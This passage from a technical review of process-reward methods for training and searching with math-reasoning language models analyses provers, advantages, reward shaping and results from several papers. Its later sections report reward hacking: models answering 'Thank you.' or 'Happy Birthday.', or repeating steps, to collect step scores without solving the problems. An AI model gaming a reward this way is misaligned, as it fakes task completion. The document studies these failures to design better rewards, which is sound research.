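The first term represents success at the whole problem, the second represents progress as measured with the prover, and α sets the weight of the second. Training uses a policy gradient, a method that makes each sampled step more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The average update is

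average of [Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)] × ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make step a more likely.

Adding an amount b(s) to the reward does not change this average if b(s) depends only on the prefix. Its contribution is b(s) times the sum of π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) over all possible steps. That sum is the gradient of the steps' total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. V^π(s) depends only on the prefix, so it can be subtracted from Q^π(s, a), and the result, A^π(s, a), can be used instead.

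If the prover is the base policy, the effective reward becomes A^π + α A^π, or (1 + α) A^π. The update points in the same direction as it would with outcome rewards alone and is only scaled by 1 + α, which a higher learning rate would also do.

This result concerns the average update with exact advantages. Individual updates are noisy, and better estimates of π's own advantages can reduce the noise. Setlur and colleagues mention a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues that estimates these advantages from fresh rollouts during training, but they expect it to help less than a well-chosen prover. The result doesn't apply to beam search, where adding π's own advantage changed the choice in the table above. But if π rarely succeeds, its advantages are close to zero and can't help in search either.

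### What the advantages add up to

Suppose a prover's chance of success starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after the first step, falls to 0.2 after the second, and ends at 0 because the third step gives a wrong answer. The advantages are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to −0.3. If the third step had given the right answer, its advantage would have been +0.8 and the total +0.7. The values in between always cancel, which leaves

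A₁ + A₂ + … + A_H = outcome − V^μ(start)

where H is the number of steps and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prover's chance at the start is the same for every attempt at a given problem. Detours and restatements therefore can't raise an attempt's total, and a policy that maximises the average total also maximises its accuracy.

This is an instance of an older idea called potential-based shaping. Reinforcement learning researchers often add bonuses to a reward that arrives rarely, and the learner then sometimes collects the bonuses and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses of the wrong form. The safe form assigns each state a number, its potential, and the bonus for moving from one state to another is the change in potential. They proved that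 such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other form may change it unless more is known about the task. Here the states are prefixes, the potential is α V^μ, and the bonus is α A^μ. A bonus of Q^μ for every step doesn't have the safe form, which is why it could reward restatements.

A bonus can change how fast a learner finds the best policy without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect on every update as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. A good potential therefore lets the learner start from better estimates.

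*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) applies the same cancellation to process rewards. The average total of A^μ along π's attempts is J(π) − J(μ), where J(π) is the average outcome of π. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this total also maximizes the outcome reward, however bad the prover μ is.

They also show that values lack this property, using a problem with two choices. The solver first takes route B or route C. On B, its second choice earns either 1 or 0, and on C it earns either 2/3 or 1/2. The best policy takes B and earns 1. A prover that chooses B but always makes the worse second choice has a value of 0 after B and 1/2 after C. Its values add up to at most 0 + 1 = 1 for B and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for C, so a policy trained to maximise the sum takes C and earns only 2/3. The prover's advantages add up to at most 1 for B and 2/3 for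 C, which correctly ranks B above C.

### Crediting each step with its own advantage

Under the usual way of assigning credit, the prover's advantages wouldn't teach the base policy anything beyond what the outcome does. A policy gradient normally credits a step with all the reward that comes after it. From a given prefix s onwards, the advantages add up to the outcome minus V^μ(s). Since V^μ(s) depends only on the prefix, it drops out of the average update, leaving the prover with no effect on that update.

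Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own advantage, not those of later steps. Formally, they treat the distribution of prefixes as fixed when they take the gradient. In the attempt that went from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.2 to 0, the first step gets a bonus of 0.3α even though the attempt failed. With outcome rewards alone, all three steps would be blamed equally. Over many attempts, outcome rewards would also show that the first step was good, but only if π sometimes succeeded from it. The prover provides that information earlier, when π can make a good start but can't yet finish.

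With step-by-step credit, the choice of prover matters because it can push the policy away from the best one. Setlur and colleagues cite the theorem on potential-based shaping as a reason to think that their effective reward keeps the same optimal policy. But the theorem is about a learner that maximises the total reward, which their update doesn't do. In the example from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, suppose π has almost learned the best policy, so its values are 1 for route B and 2/3 for route C. The prover's advantages for these first steps are 0 and 1/2, which makes the effective rewards 1 and 2/3 + α/2. If α is greater than 2/3, the update pushes π towards C and away from the best policy. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 and α = 3 in their reinforcement learning experiments.

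### How strong should the prover be?

The most capable model available may be a poor choice of prover because it may be able to solve the problem from any starting point. One of the paper's examples is to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. A good first step is to subtract the second equation from twice the first, which eliminates y. A bad first step is to claim that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A strong prover detects the error, or ignores it and starts again, and reaches x = 1, y = 7 either way. Its chance of success doesn't change, so both steps have an advantage of zero. A weaker prover that builds on whatever step it is given can distinguish the two, because after the bad step it subtracts the second equation from the false one and ends with x = 3, y = −1.

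A prover can also be too weak, because one that fails from everywhere gives every step the same score too. To vary the strength smoothly, Setlur and colleagues use best-of-K policies, which sample K solutions from π and submit the one a verifier scores highest. If the verifier always recognises a right answer, such a policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, by the same reasoning as for hard labels. For a step that raises π's own chance from 0.10 to 0.30, this gives:

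| K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The step appears twice as valuable when measured by the best-of-4 prover's chances of success as when measured by π's own. With best-of-32, the step appears to add almost nothing, because the prover would almost certainly have succeeded without it.

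The best K depends on how hard the problem is. A step that raises π's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03 has an advantage of 0.02 at K = 1, 0.08 at K = 4 and 0.35 at K = 32. A prover that is far too strong for the first step is about right for this one. If π's chance is zero both before and after a step, the advantage is zero for every K.

A best-of-K prover also keeps the ranking of two steps from the same prefix, since 1 − (1 − Q)^K always rises with Q, and changes only the size of the difference between them. For small changes in Q, a best-of-4 prover multiplies the difference by about 3.9 when π's chance of success is 1 percent, by 0.5 when it is 50 percent, and by 0.004 when it is 90 percent, so training gives more weight to progress on hard problems and less to progress on easy ones. Detecting that π has ranked two steps in the wrong order requires a different model as the prover.

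### Two conditions on the prover

Setlur and colleagues state a theorem about which provers help. It considers a single small update with α = 1, exact values for every possible step, and a policy whose probabilities can change independently at every prefix. According to the theorem, the improvement in π's average value is at least a constant times the learning rate times

variance of A^μ + average of A^μ × A^π

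where both terms range over the steps that π might write. The first term is large if the prover distinguishes π's steps, giving some a much higher advantage than others. The second measures alignment, and becomes negative if the prover and the base policy tend to rank steps in opposite orders. A good prover should therefore distinguish the steps without disagreeing too much about their order. Setlur and colleagues call such a prover complementary. It can be weaker than π, since neither condition refers to how often the prover succeeds.

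The proof has a sign error, in both the October and the conference versions. It correctly shows that the improvement is at least as large as the fall in the prover's average advantage from the old policy to the new one, but then writes this fall as a rise. A direct calculation for a small learning rate gives an improvement of approximately the learning rate times

variance of A^π + average of A^μ × A^π

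The first term is now the variance of the base policy's own advantages, which is the improvement that outcome rewards alone would give. The prover contributes only through the alignment term. Since π's advantages average zero, that term equals the correlation between the two sets of advantages multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Both conditions still matter, but neither is enough alone. A prover that separates steps sharply, but in a way unrelated to π's chances, adds no immediate improvement. It could still help after many updates, if π learns to write openings and only later learns to finish them.

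The correction also weakens a remark about best-of-K provers. Setlur and colleagues argue that, when π's chance of success is below about 1/K, such a prover makes the distinguishability term K² times as large. But for small Q, the prover's chance of success, 1 − (1 − Q)^K, is close to KQ, so A^μ is about K times A^π. The average update then has the same direction as with outcome rewards alone and is 1 + αK times as long.

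Requiring a complementary prover is compatible with the finding by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that any prover works. They ask which policy is best once a learner has maximised the total reward, whereas Setlur and colleagues ask how much a learner improves with each update. If a prover can solve the problem from any unfinished attempt, its advantages are zero until the last step, where a wrong answer gets −1. If a prover never succeeds, its advantages are also zero until the last step, where a right answer gets +1. Both sets of advantages are valid rewards in the sense of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, and both equal the outcome reward up to a constant.

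The main theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie concerns learning from a fixed set of attempts with only a total reward for each. One can fit step rewards whose sums match the totals, then train on the fitted rewards. They prove that this needs no more data than true step rewards would, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the steps that a good policy would take, and there is no guarantee if the data contain none of those steps. Setlur and colleagues want the prover to help find such steps, so the theorem does not show that process rewards are unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie themselves distinguish their analysis of fixed data from reward shaping that aims to improve exploration.

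The theorem is valuable because it requires the data to cover only individual states and steps, not whole attempts, and the difference can be exponential. But when a language model's state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole attempt, so the two requirements become essentially the same, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note.

### A hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem with exact values. A small neural network writes ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15, and gets a reward of 1 if its output contains a hidden run of five, such as 3 6 0 3 5, and 0 otherwise. The prover is a simple program that is given the hidden run. Whenever the latest symbols match the beginning of the run, it favours the correct next symbol by an amount that depends on a number called its strength. The network was first trained to imitate a prover with strength 5.

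With a prover of strength 10, the effective reward brought the network to 100 percent accuracy in 350 iterations according to the October version, and in under 1,000 according to the conference version. With only outcome rewards, the network needed more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside that range, advantages were close to zero at most prefixes, because weaker provers couldn't finish a partly correct run and stronger ones could produce the whole run from almost any prefix.

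The researchers also stopped training after 100 iterations and sampled many outputs from each network. As N increased, the chance that at least one of N outputs was correct grew five times faster for the network trained on the effective reward. That network had learned to write parts of the run, so it produced the whole run by chance more often.

The toy problem is a favourable case because each correct symbol is visible progress, only one route leads to the reward, and the prover has the answer built in.

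### Search on MATH

For their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH to obtain three base policies. They estimated values in the same way as Math-Shepherd's soft labels, with about 20 rollouts per prefix. For each base policy, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes with estimated values and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to predict those values. These process advantage verifiers (PAVs) predict values, and subtracting one prediction from the next gives the advantage. For a best-of-K prover, Setlur and colleagues apply the formula 1 − (1 − Q)^K to the predicted value of π.

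Beam search scored each prefix by its predicted effective reward, with a best-of-4 prover and α between 0.2 and 0.5. The comparison method sampled complete solutions and used an outcome-trained verifier to choose one. Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate for the same number of solutions.

The paper gives two sets of figures for how much computation search with PAVs saves. In the abstract, search with PAVs is 1.5 to 5 times as efficient, and the graphs show 5 times for the 2-billion-parameter model, 2 times for the 9-billion and 1.5 times for the 27-billion. The text of the search section instead gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. The lower figures are safer to use.

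This comparison is mostly between beam search and sampling complete solutions, so it doesn't isolate the advantage term. In a second comparison that does isolate it, using the 9-billion-parameter model, beam search with the effective reward was 8 times as efficient as beam search that ranked prefixes by predicted value alone. This effect is surprisingly large because the best-of-4 advantage is calculated from the same predicted values, so the search had no new source of information.

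Another of their experiments suggests a partial explanation. They used each score to predict whether an unfinished solution would end correctly, and the effective reward made fewer mistakes than the predicted value, especially in the early steps. The exact value is the chance of ending correctly, so no score could predict this better. The predicted values must therefore have contained errors, and including the previous prefix's value may have corrected some of them. The advantage may have helped the search partly by correcting these errors and partly, as Setlur and colleagues argue, by keeping more varied prefixes in the beam. Consistent with their argument, they found that search with PAVs was more likely to include at least one right answer among its final solutions.

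For the 2-billion model, best-of-4 was the best prover at every beam size, ahead of both best-of-2 and best-of-32, much as the formula suggests. Setlur and colleagues also tried the three Gemma models as provers for one another. The 2-billion base policy did best with the 9-billion prover, and the 9-billion base policy with the 27-billion one. But the 27-billion base policy did better with the weaker 9-billion prover than with the 27-billion one. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the weaker model distinguished steps that the stronger one scored alike. The stronger prover was also the base policy's own model, so the result may reflect the benefit of using a different model more than the benefit of using a weaker one.

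### Reinforcement learning on MATH

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues started with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, further fine-tuned on their own correct solutions, and trained each with either outcome rewards alone or the effective reward. With the effective reward, accuracy reached about 25.8 percent for the smaller model and 55.7 percent for the larger, and three runs of each gave nearly identical results. According to the main text, both models finished more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, but a more detailed graph in the conference version's appendix shows a 6-point difference for the larger one. With the effective reward, the smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many iterations, and the larger one in about a fifth.

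PAVs reduce computation by less than they reduce iterations, because scoring every step takes a lot of computation. Setlur and colleagues estimate that training the smaller model to the same accuracy took 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with PAVs and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ without, a reduction of a little over half. Training the verifier takes additional computation, about ten times as much as training an outcome verifier.

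They tried the original 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models as provers, and the smaller one worked better for both base policies. So a 2-billion prover improved a 9-billion model that was already more accurate, although ordinary imitation of the weaker model would have been a poor way to do this. The provers stayed fixed during training and soon fell behind the smaller base policy too, but their advantages remained useful.

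It's harder to say why the 2-billion prover worked so well for the 2-billion base policy. The two were close relatives at the start of training, and a prover identical to π should add nothing on average. The larger updates probably weren't the cause, because the training used Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels changes in scale. The verifier may have reduced noise, since it had learned from many rollouts, whereas outcome rewards supply one success or failure per attempt. The base policy also moved away from the fixed prover as it learned, so their advantages would have differed more over time. A run that updated the prover to match π throughout would help separate these explanations, but Setlur and colleagues couldn't update the prover during training.

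Setlur and colleagues tested one way to make a strong prover useful. A prover that can solve a problem from any starting point might still finish sooner after a good step, so they reduced its reward for each further step it needed. The 9-billion-parameter prover still did worse than the ordinary 2-billion one when training the 2-billion base policy. The researchers explain that strong provers tend to ignore the text they are given and write their own solution from the beginning, which takes about as long from a good prefix as from a bad one. Such a prover's success therefore shows little about the partial work it was given.

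### Problems that 256 samples had failed to solve

Setlur and colleagues also tested the method on problems that the original fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model solved more of these after training with PAVs than after training with outcome rewards, even with only 16 or 32 attempts. Most remained unsolved with either method, as the success rates on the graph reach only about 15 percent.

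These problems were unsolved only in the sense that none of the model's sampled attempts had succeeded, and the model may have been able to solve some of them from the start. The researchers also had the answers to all of them.

Setlur and colleagues needed known answers throughout. A script compared each rollout's final answer with the known one, and this comparison supplied both the values that the verifiers learned and the outcome reward in reinforcement learning. A trained verifier can score a partial solution without seeing the answer, and the search experiments used it this way on the test problems, but known answers were still needed to tell whether the scores had led the search to correct solutions. Later work on progress rewards has tried other provers and tasks, but Setlur and colleagues tested theirs only on competition problems that people had already solved.

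## What happens when training or search rewards correctness, progress or both?

Models rewarded only for correct steps learn to write steps that are hard to fault, but can fail to solve the problem. Progress rewards have done better in search and training, but the studies usually changed other things too. Most of the methods that worked also based part of the reward on the final answer.

### Adding up correctness scores

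In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) came closest to rewarding correctness alone. They trained a step scorer on PRM800K's human labels, then used its scores to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the rewards from that step onwards. Advantages largely cancel in that sum, but correctness scores accumulate, so every extra step that the scorer accepts raises the total.

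In one of their examples, a model writes three steps of preliminary remarks about rotating a point in the complex plane, then attempts a solution in six steps and gets the wrong answer. The table shows the credit for each step before any comparison with other attempts.

| Step | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit when the worst scores dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preliminary) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
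| 2 (preliminary) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (preliminary) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution, first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding the scores gives the preliminary remarks large positive credit and every solution step negative credit. Even step 4, which scored well, gets negative credit because the scores of later steps count against it. The update therefore trains the model to write more preliminaries and attempt fewer solutions.

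Cheng and colleagues propose giving every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and giving later steps no credit. In practice they use a smooth approximation, which weights each score r by exp(−r/T) and divides by the sum of the weights. The last column uses T = 1, while training used T = 0.1, which comes closer to the exact minimum. All nine steps now get negative credit, and the first error's credit is the most negative.

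When the step scores were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum method, it reached 49.3 percent, slightly better than the 48.3 percent from outcome rewards alone, even though the step scores required no known answers during this training. But these last two figures come from the best saved version of the model, and training with step scores alone always broke down eventually. In the main run this happened at update 270, when step scores rose and accuracy fell sharply.

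By then the model had learned to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. These responses contain no mathematical error, and the scorer reads from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow.

Supplying the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of the lead over outcome rewards alone came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5 and outcome rewards alone scored 60.0. The lead averaged 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The combination also beat outcome rewards alone with two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

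Checking final answers against known ones didn't prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker began to accept some long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were right. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates. The step scorer didn't flag the repetition either, much as the Qwen verifiers accepted nearly every duplicated step.

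Other researchers have seen models exploit step rewards by repeating themselves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward of any attempt that loops without reaching the exact answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

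### Shorter and more cautious reasoning

Step scores can also make a model write too little. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports this for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves math problems that include images. The researchers used GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at a problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and another gave each step its own score as well as the outcome reward. Both versions ended up less accurate on 500 test problems than a version trained with outcome rewards alone, and the model wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps.

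The researchers blame the scorer's training labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error rarely lead to a correct answer, so the scorer learned to give low scores to the later parts of solutions. The model then avoided those parts and relied more on simple heuristics and familiar patterns. Averaging the scores probably made this worse, since one more step can lower an already high average.

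Both versions kept the outcome reward, so the comparison doesn't test correctness alone. The scorer's labels were also mixed, with many hard labels from rollouts and others from solutions with deliberately inserted misreadings of the image.

### The Prefix Utility Model

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, reward progress instead. Their Prefix Utility Model (PUM) learns from what they call gain:

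gain = success rate with the prefix − success rate without it

These success rates come from small language models, which the researchers call students. If a student solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts from scratch and in 5 of 8 after reading a prefix, the prefix's gain is 3/8. In Setlur and colleagues' terms, the students are provers, and the gain of a prefix is the sum of the advantages of all its steps.

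PUM is a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to rank pairs of partial solutions, or prefixes. To create the prefixes, seven models wrote 20,000 solutions to problems from MATH's training set, and the researchers cut each solution off at several points. Six student models, averaging 2 billion parameters, wrote eight continuations from each prefix. The researchers put each student's gains on a common scale, averaged them, and built 280,000 pairs of prefixes for the same problem, each labelled with the better prefix or as a tie. Some pairs come from different solutions and have nearly equal lengths, so PUM can't simply prefer the longer prefix.

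Gain, which Zhou and colleagues present as an alternative to value, is almost the same as value in these comparisons. Both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels the success rate without a prefix and leaves the difference between the two values, apart from a scaling factor for each student. Any advantage over an ordinary value model must come mainly from other choices, such as averaging over six solvers or learning to rank prefixes instead of predicting exact success rates.

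The students' gains changed as a measure of progress should. The average gain rose with prefix length in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrongly it stayed near zero at first and fell sharply later. Students of similar ability were more likely to benefit from the same prefixes. Giving the weaker students more weight made PUM better at choosing among solutions from a weaker model, and giving the stronger students more weight helped with a stronger model. This supports the view that progress depends on who continues the work.

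### Searching with PUM

Zhou and colleagues compared PUM with three other scorers in beam search on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B generated the solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, where N is the number of continuations sampled at each stage.

| Scorer | Qwen, N = 4 | Qwen, N = 20 | Qwen, N = 100 | Llama, N = 4 | Llama, N = 20 | Llama, N = 100 |
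|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUM | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Conditional reward model | 67.6 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| Value model | 65.6 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Step scorer | 66.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 23.0 |

With the step scorer, Llama solved about half as many problems at N = 100 as at N = 4. A larger search finds more good prefixes, but also more bad ones that the scorer rates highly. In the published examples, search with the step scorer favoured long, repetitive solutions, some of which continued after giving the right answer.

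PUM also missed errors. One problem asks for the tangent to a curve, and the right answer is y = (e/4)x + e/4. The solution PUM selected found the correct slope and set up the correct equation, but simplified it incorrectly to y = (e/4)x + 3e/4. The solution the step scorer selected reached the same correct equation and was more than three times as long, but gave no final answer.

The 50.6-point gap between PUM and the step scorer on Llama is weaker evidence for rewarding progress over correctness than its size suggests, because the step scorer learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and Zhou and colleagues didn't include a verifier trained on human judgements of correctness. The conditional reward model, which learns how partial solutions relate to final outcomes, also used Math-Shepherd's labels, and it closed 42.6 points of the gap.

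PUM also ranked each prefix by its total gain, which is the same as ranking by value when the prefixes are for the same problem. The search therefore didn't reward the latest step's progress the way Setlur and colleagues recommend. Its results show that a good estimate of the chance of success can guide a search well.

### Training with PUM

In reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues divided each solution into at most eight segments and rewarded each segment by how much it raised PUM's score. The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training.

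| Step reward | With outcome rewards | Without outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.21 | – |
| PUM | 58.09 | 57.21 |
| Step scorer | 53.55 | 47.89 |
| Value model | 49.22 | 48.78 |

Adding PUM to outcome rewards increased the number of test problems solved by 26, out of 902. Adding either of the other scorers gave worse results than using outcome rewards alone.

Without outcome rewards, training with the step scorer or the value model improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. The model being trained wrote longer and longer solutions that earned high scores but more often had wrong answers. Training with PUM remained stable and did better than training with outcome rewards alone, although PUM had already learned from known answers through the students' rollouts.

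The value model failed even though its reward also measured progress, as the change in predicted value from one segment to the next. Such a reward favours right answers when the values are exact, but a learned scorer may overrate some wrong endings, which the policy can then learn to produce. Rewarding the change in a score prevents a model from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it doesn't correct errors in the score itself.

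Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on 5,700 problems it had failed to solve in 16 attempts. After 20 updates, training with PUM alone was about 21 points ahead of training with outcome rewards alone, which needed about 5.4 times as many updates to approach the same level. Outcome rewards provide no learning signal until an attempt succeeds, so the model must have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally.

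### Promise and progress in agent tasks

Actions on a website are harder to mark right or wrong than steps in a calculation. An agent can undo a wrong click with the back button, and it may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) therefore judge each action by its promise (the chance of eventual success after the action) and its progress (the change in that chance).

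AgentPRM is trained to reduce two errors:

loss = error in promise + β × error in progress

Suppose the true chances after two successive actions are 0.3 and 0.6. One scorer predicts 0.4 and 0.7, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.5. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the promise term penalises both scorers equally. The progress term penalises only the second, which predicted a rise of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The progress term therefore adds a penalty for misjudging the effect of an action. It doesn't change what the scorer should predict, because a perfect scorer would have no error in either term.

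AgentPRM outputs one number, its estimate of promise, and the search ranks actions by it. An accurate estimate of promise would already favour the login page, because the agent can't post without logging in.

Xi and colleagues compared AgentPRM, a value model and an outcome-trained scorer in beam search with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping eight partial attempts at a time and trying eight actions from each. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, AgentPRM scored 76.0, the value model 54.5 and the outcome-trained scorer 57.0. On TextCraft, where an agent crafts Minecraft items, they scored 56.7, 44.3 and 43.3 respectively. On BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM and the value model were almost level at 89.8 and 89.1.

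Removing the progress term lowered performance on the agent tasks, so the term seems to help. It probably doesn't explain AgentPRM's whole lead on WebShop, because AgentPRM also used a different method to estimate its training labels. A scorer trained on rollout labels reached 70.5 on WebShop, far above the value model. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, AgentPRM led the outcome-trained scorer by only half a point, 73.4 to 72.9.

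### Progress during long reasoning

Reasoning models often try several approaches before they answer, and an outcome reward is the same for a direct route and a wandering one if both reach the correct answer. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, add a bonus for progress along the way. They divide the reasoning into episodes, for example at "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each episode, they make the model stop and give its best answer. The bonus for an episode is how much it changes the chance that this forced answer is right.

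The aim is to reduce cumulative regret, the sum over all episodes of the gap between the model's chance of success and that of the best possible policy given the same number of episodes. Suppose the best policy would have an 80 percent chance of success after each of three episodes. If the model's chances are 20, 50 and 80 percent, its regret is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9. If they are 20, 20 and 80 percent, its regret is 1.2, even though its final chance is the same. If both models were stopped after the second episode, the first would have a 50 percent chance of success and the second only 20 percent.

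Qu and colleagues found that existing reasoning models often don't make steady progress. On harder questions, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 often did better by reasoning briefly several times and taking a majority vote than by using the same computation for one long attempt. Training with the progress bonus raised accuracy about two to three times as much as training with outcome rewards alone. These models also needed about a third fewer tokens (short pieces of text) than models trained only on outcomes.

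The prover here is the same language model as the policy, but it has to answer immediately. Measuring the bonus this way takes less compute than full rollouts. However, Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations affect forced answers most, so the bonus may undervalue plans. A plan that helps three episodes later might get no bonus at first, and the calculations that carry it out would get it instead.

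### Scoring steps only when the answer is right

Another way to combine the two judgements is to count step quality only when the answer is correct. *SCOPE-RL* does this in the second of its two training stages, after a first stage that helps the model reach correct answers on hard problems.

In the first stage, a teacher model that knows the final answer breaks each problem into a chain of sub-questions. If fewer than half of the policy's eight attempts at the original problem succeed, the policy must also answer the sub-questions. Half the reward measures progress along this one known route, as the fraction of sub-answers the policy gets right before its first mistake. The policy earns the other half only if every sub-answer and the final answer are right. For example, a policy that gets the first two of four sub-answers right and the third wrong earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

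In the second stage, the model returns to the original problems. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the reasoning. For a right answer, a language model sorts the steps into five categories, and the reward is

u × (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20r)(1 − 0.25b)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

where N is the number of steps and the letters are the shares of steps that are useful (u), mechanical (m), redundant (r), needless backtracking (b) and erroneous (e).

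Errors have the largest penalty, but that penalty has little effect on the total reward. A solution with the right answer and 12 useful steps, 4 mechanical, 2 redundant, 1 backtracking and 1 erroneous has a reward of about 0.223. Turning the error into a correct mechanical step raises the reward by about 2 percent, while deleting an existing mechanical step instead raises it by about 6 percent. The formula mostly rewards a high proportion of useful steps and a short solution.

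The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reflect this. The table shows its average accuracy and length on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, DAPO-Math | Tokens, DAPO-Math | Accuracy, Big-Math | Tokens, Big-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | 55.80 | 6,936 | 53.58 | 8,228 |
| First stage only | 65.86 | 6,948 | 62.36 | 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.35 | 5,815 | 64.79 | 5,994 |

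The training problems came from DAPO-Math and Big-Math. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage. The second stage mainly shortened the solutions on DAPO-Math and improved accuracy a little more on Big-Math.

The second stage could also make the model worse. The first-stage model had 65.86 percent accuracy. Training it further without the useful-step term, the penalties or the length term in the reward lowered accuracy to 58.81, 60.86 and 63.33 percent respectively. Even with the full reward, the second stage left the model able to solve fewer problems when given many attempts. On the two 2025 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first-stage model solved 28 of 30 problems at least once in 128 tries, and the final model solved 25. Favoring tidy solutions may be a disadvantage on very hard problems, where one success in many attempts is enough.

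*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* uses a similar rule to avoid the overly cautious reasoning that its step scores had caused. A right answer normally gets a reward of 1, but less if the scorer's rating drops sharply between two steps. A wrong answer always gets 0. The researchers had found that the scorer still located errors and compared solutions well during training, even when its raw scores made a poor reward. The model did better with this rule than with outcome rewards alone, and its average on six benchmarks rose from 54.7 before reinforcement learning to 58.2.

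Requiring a right answer makes step scores much harder to exploit, but it also removes those scores from failed attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn zero under both rules. Only SCOPE-RL's first stage can reward partial work on such a problem, and it needs a final answer and sub-answers worked out in advance.

### When no process reward helped

Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek, in its report on the R1 reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

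Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, describe a broader failure. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of deduction puzzle. In one kind, the model must work out a particular price from a list of relations between the prices of restaurant dishes. In half of these puzzles the price can't be worked out, so the right answer is "Unknown".

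They tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps and of combining step rewards with outcome rewards. The step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, from measures of the model's uncertainty, or from rules that compared intermediate values with the true ones. None of these designs helped any of the models on either kind of puzzle. They give no separate scores for the attempts, so one can't tell how close any of them came to helping.

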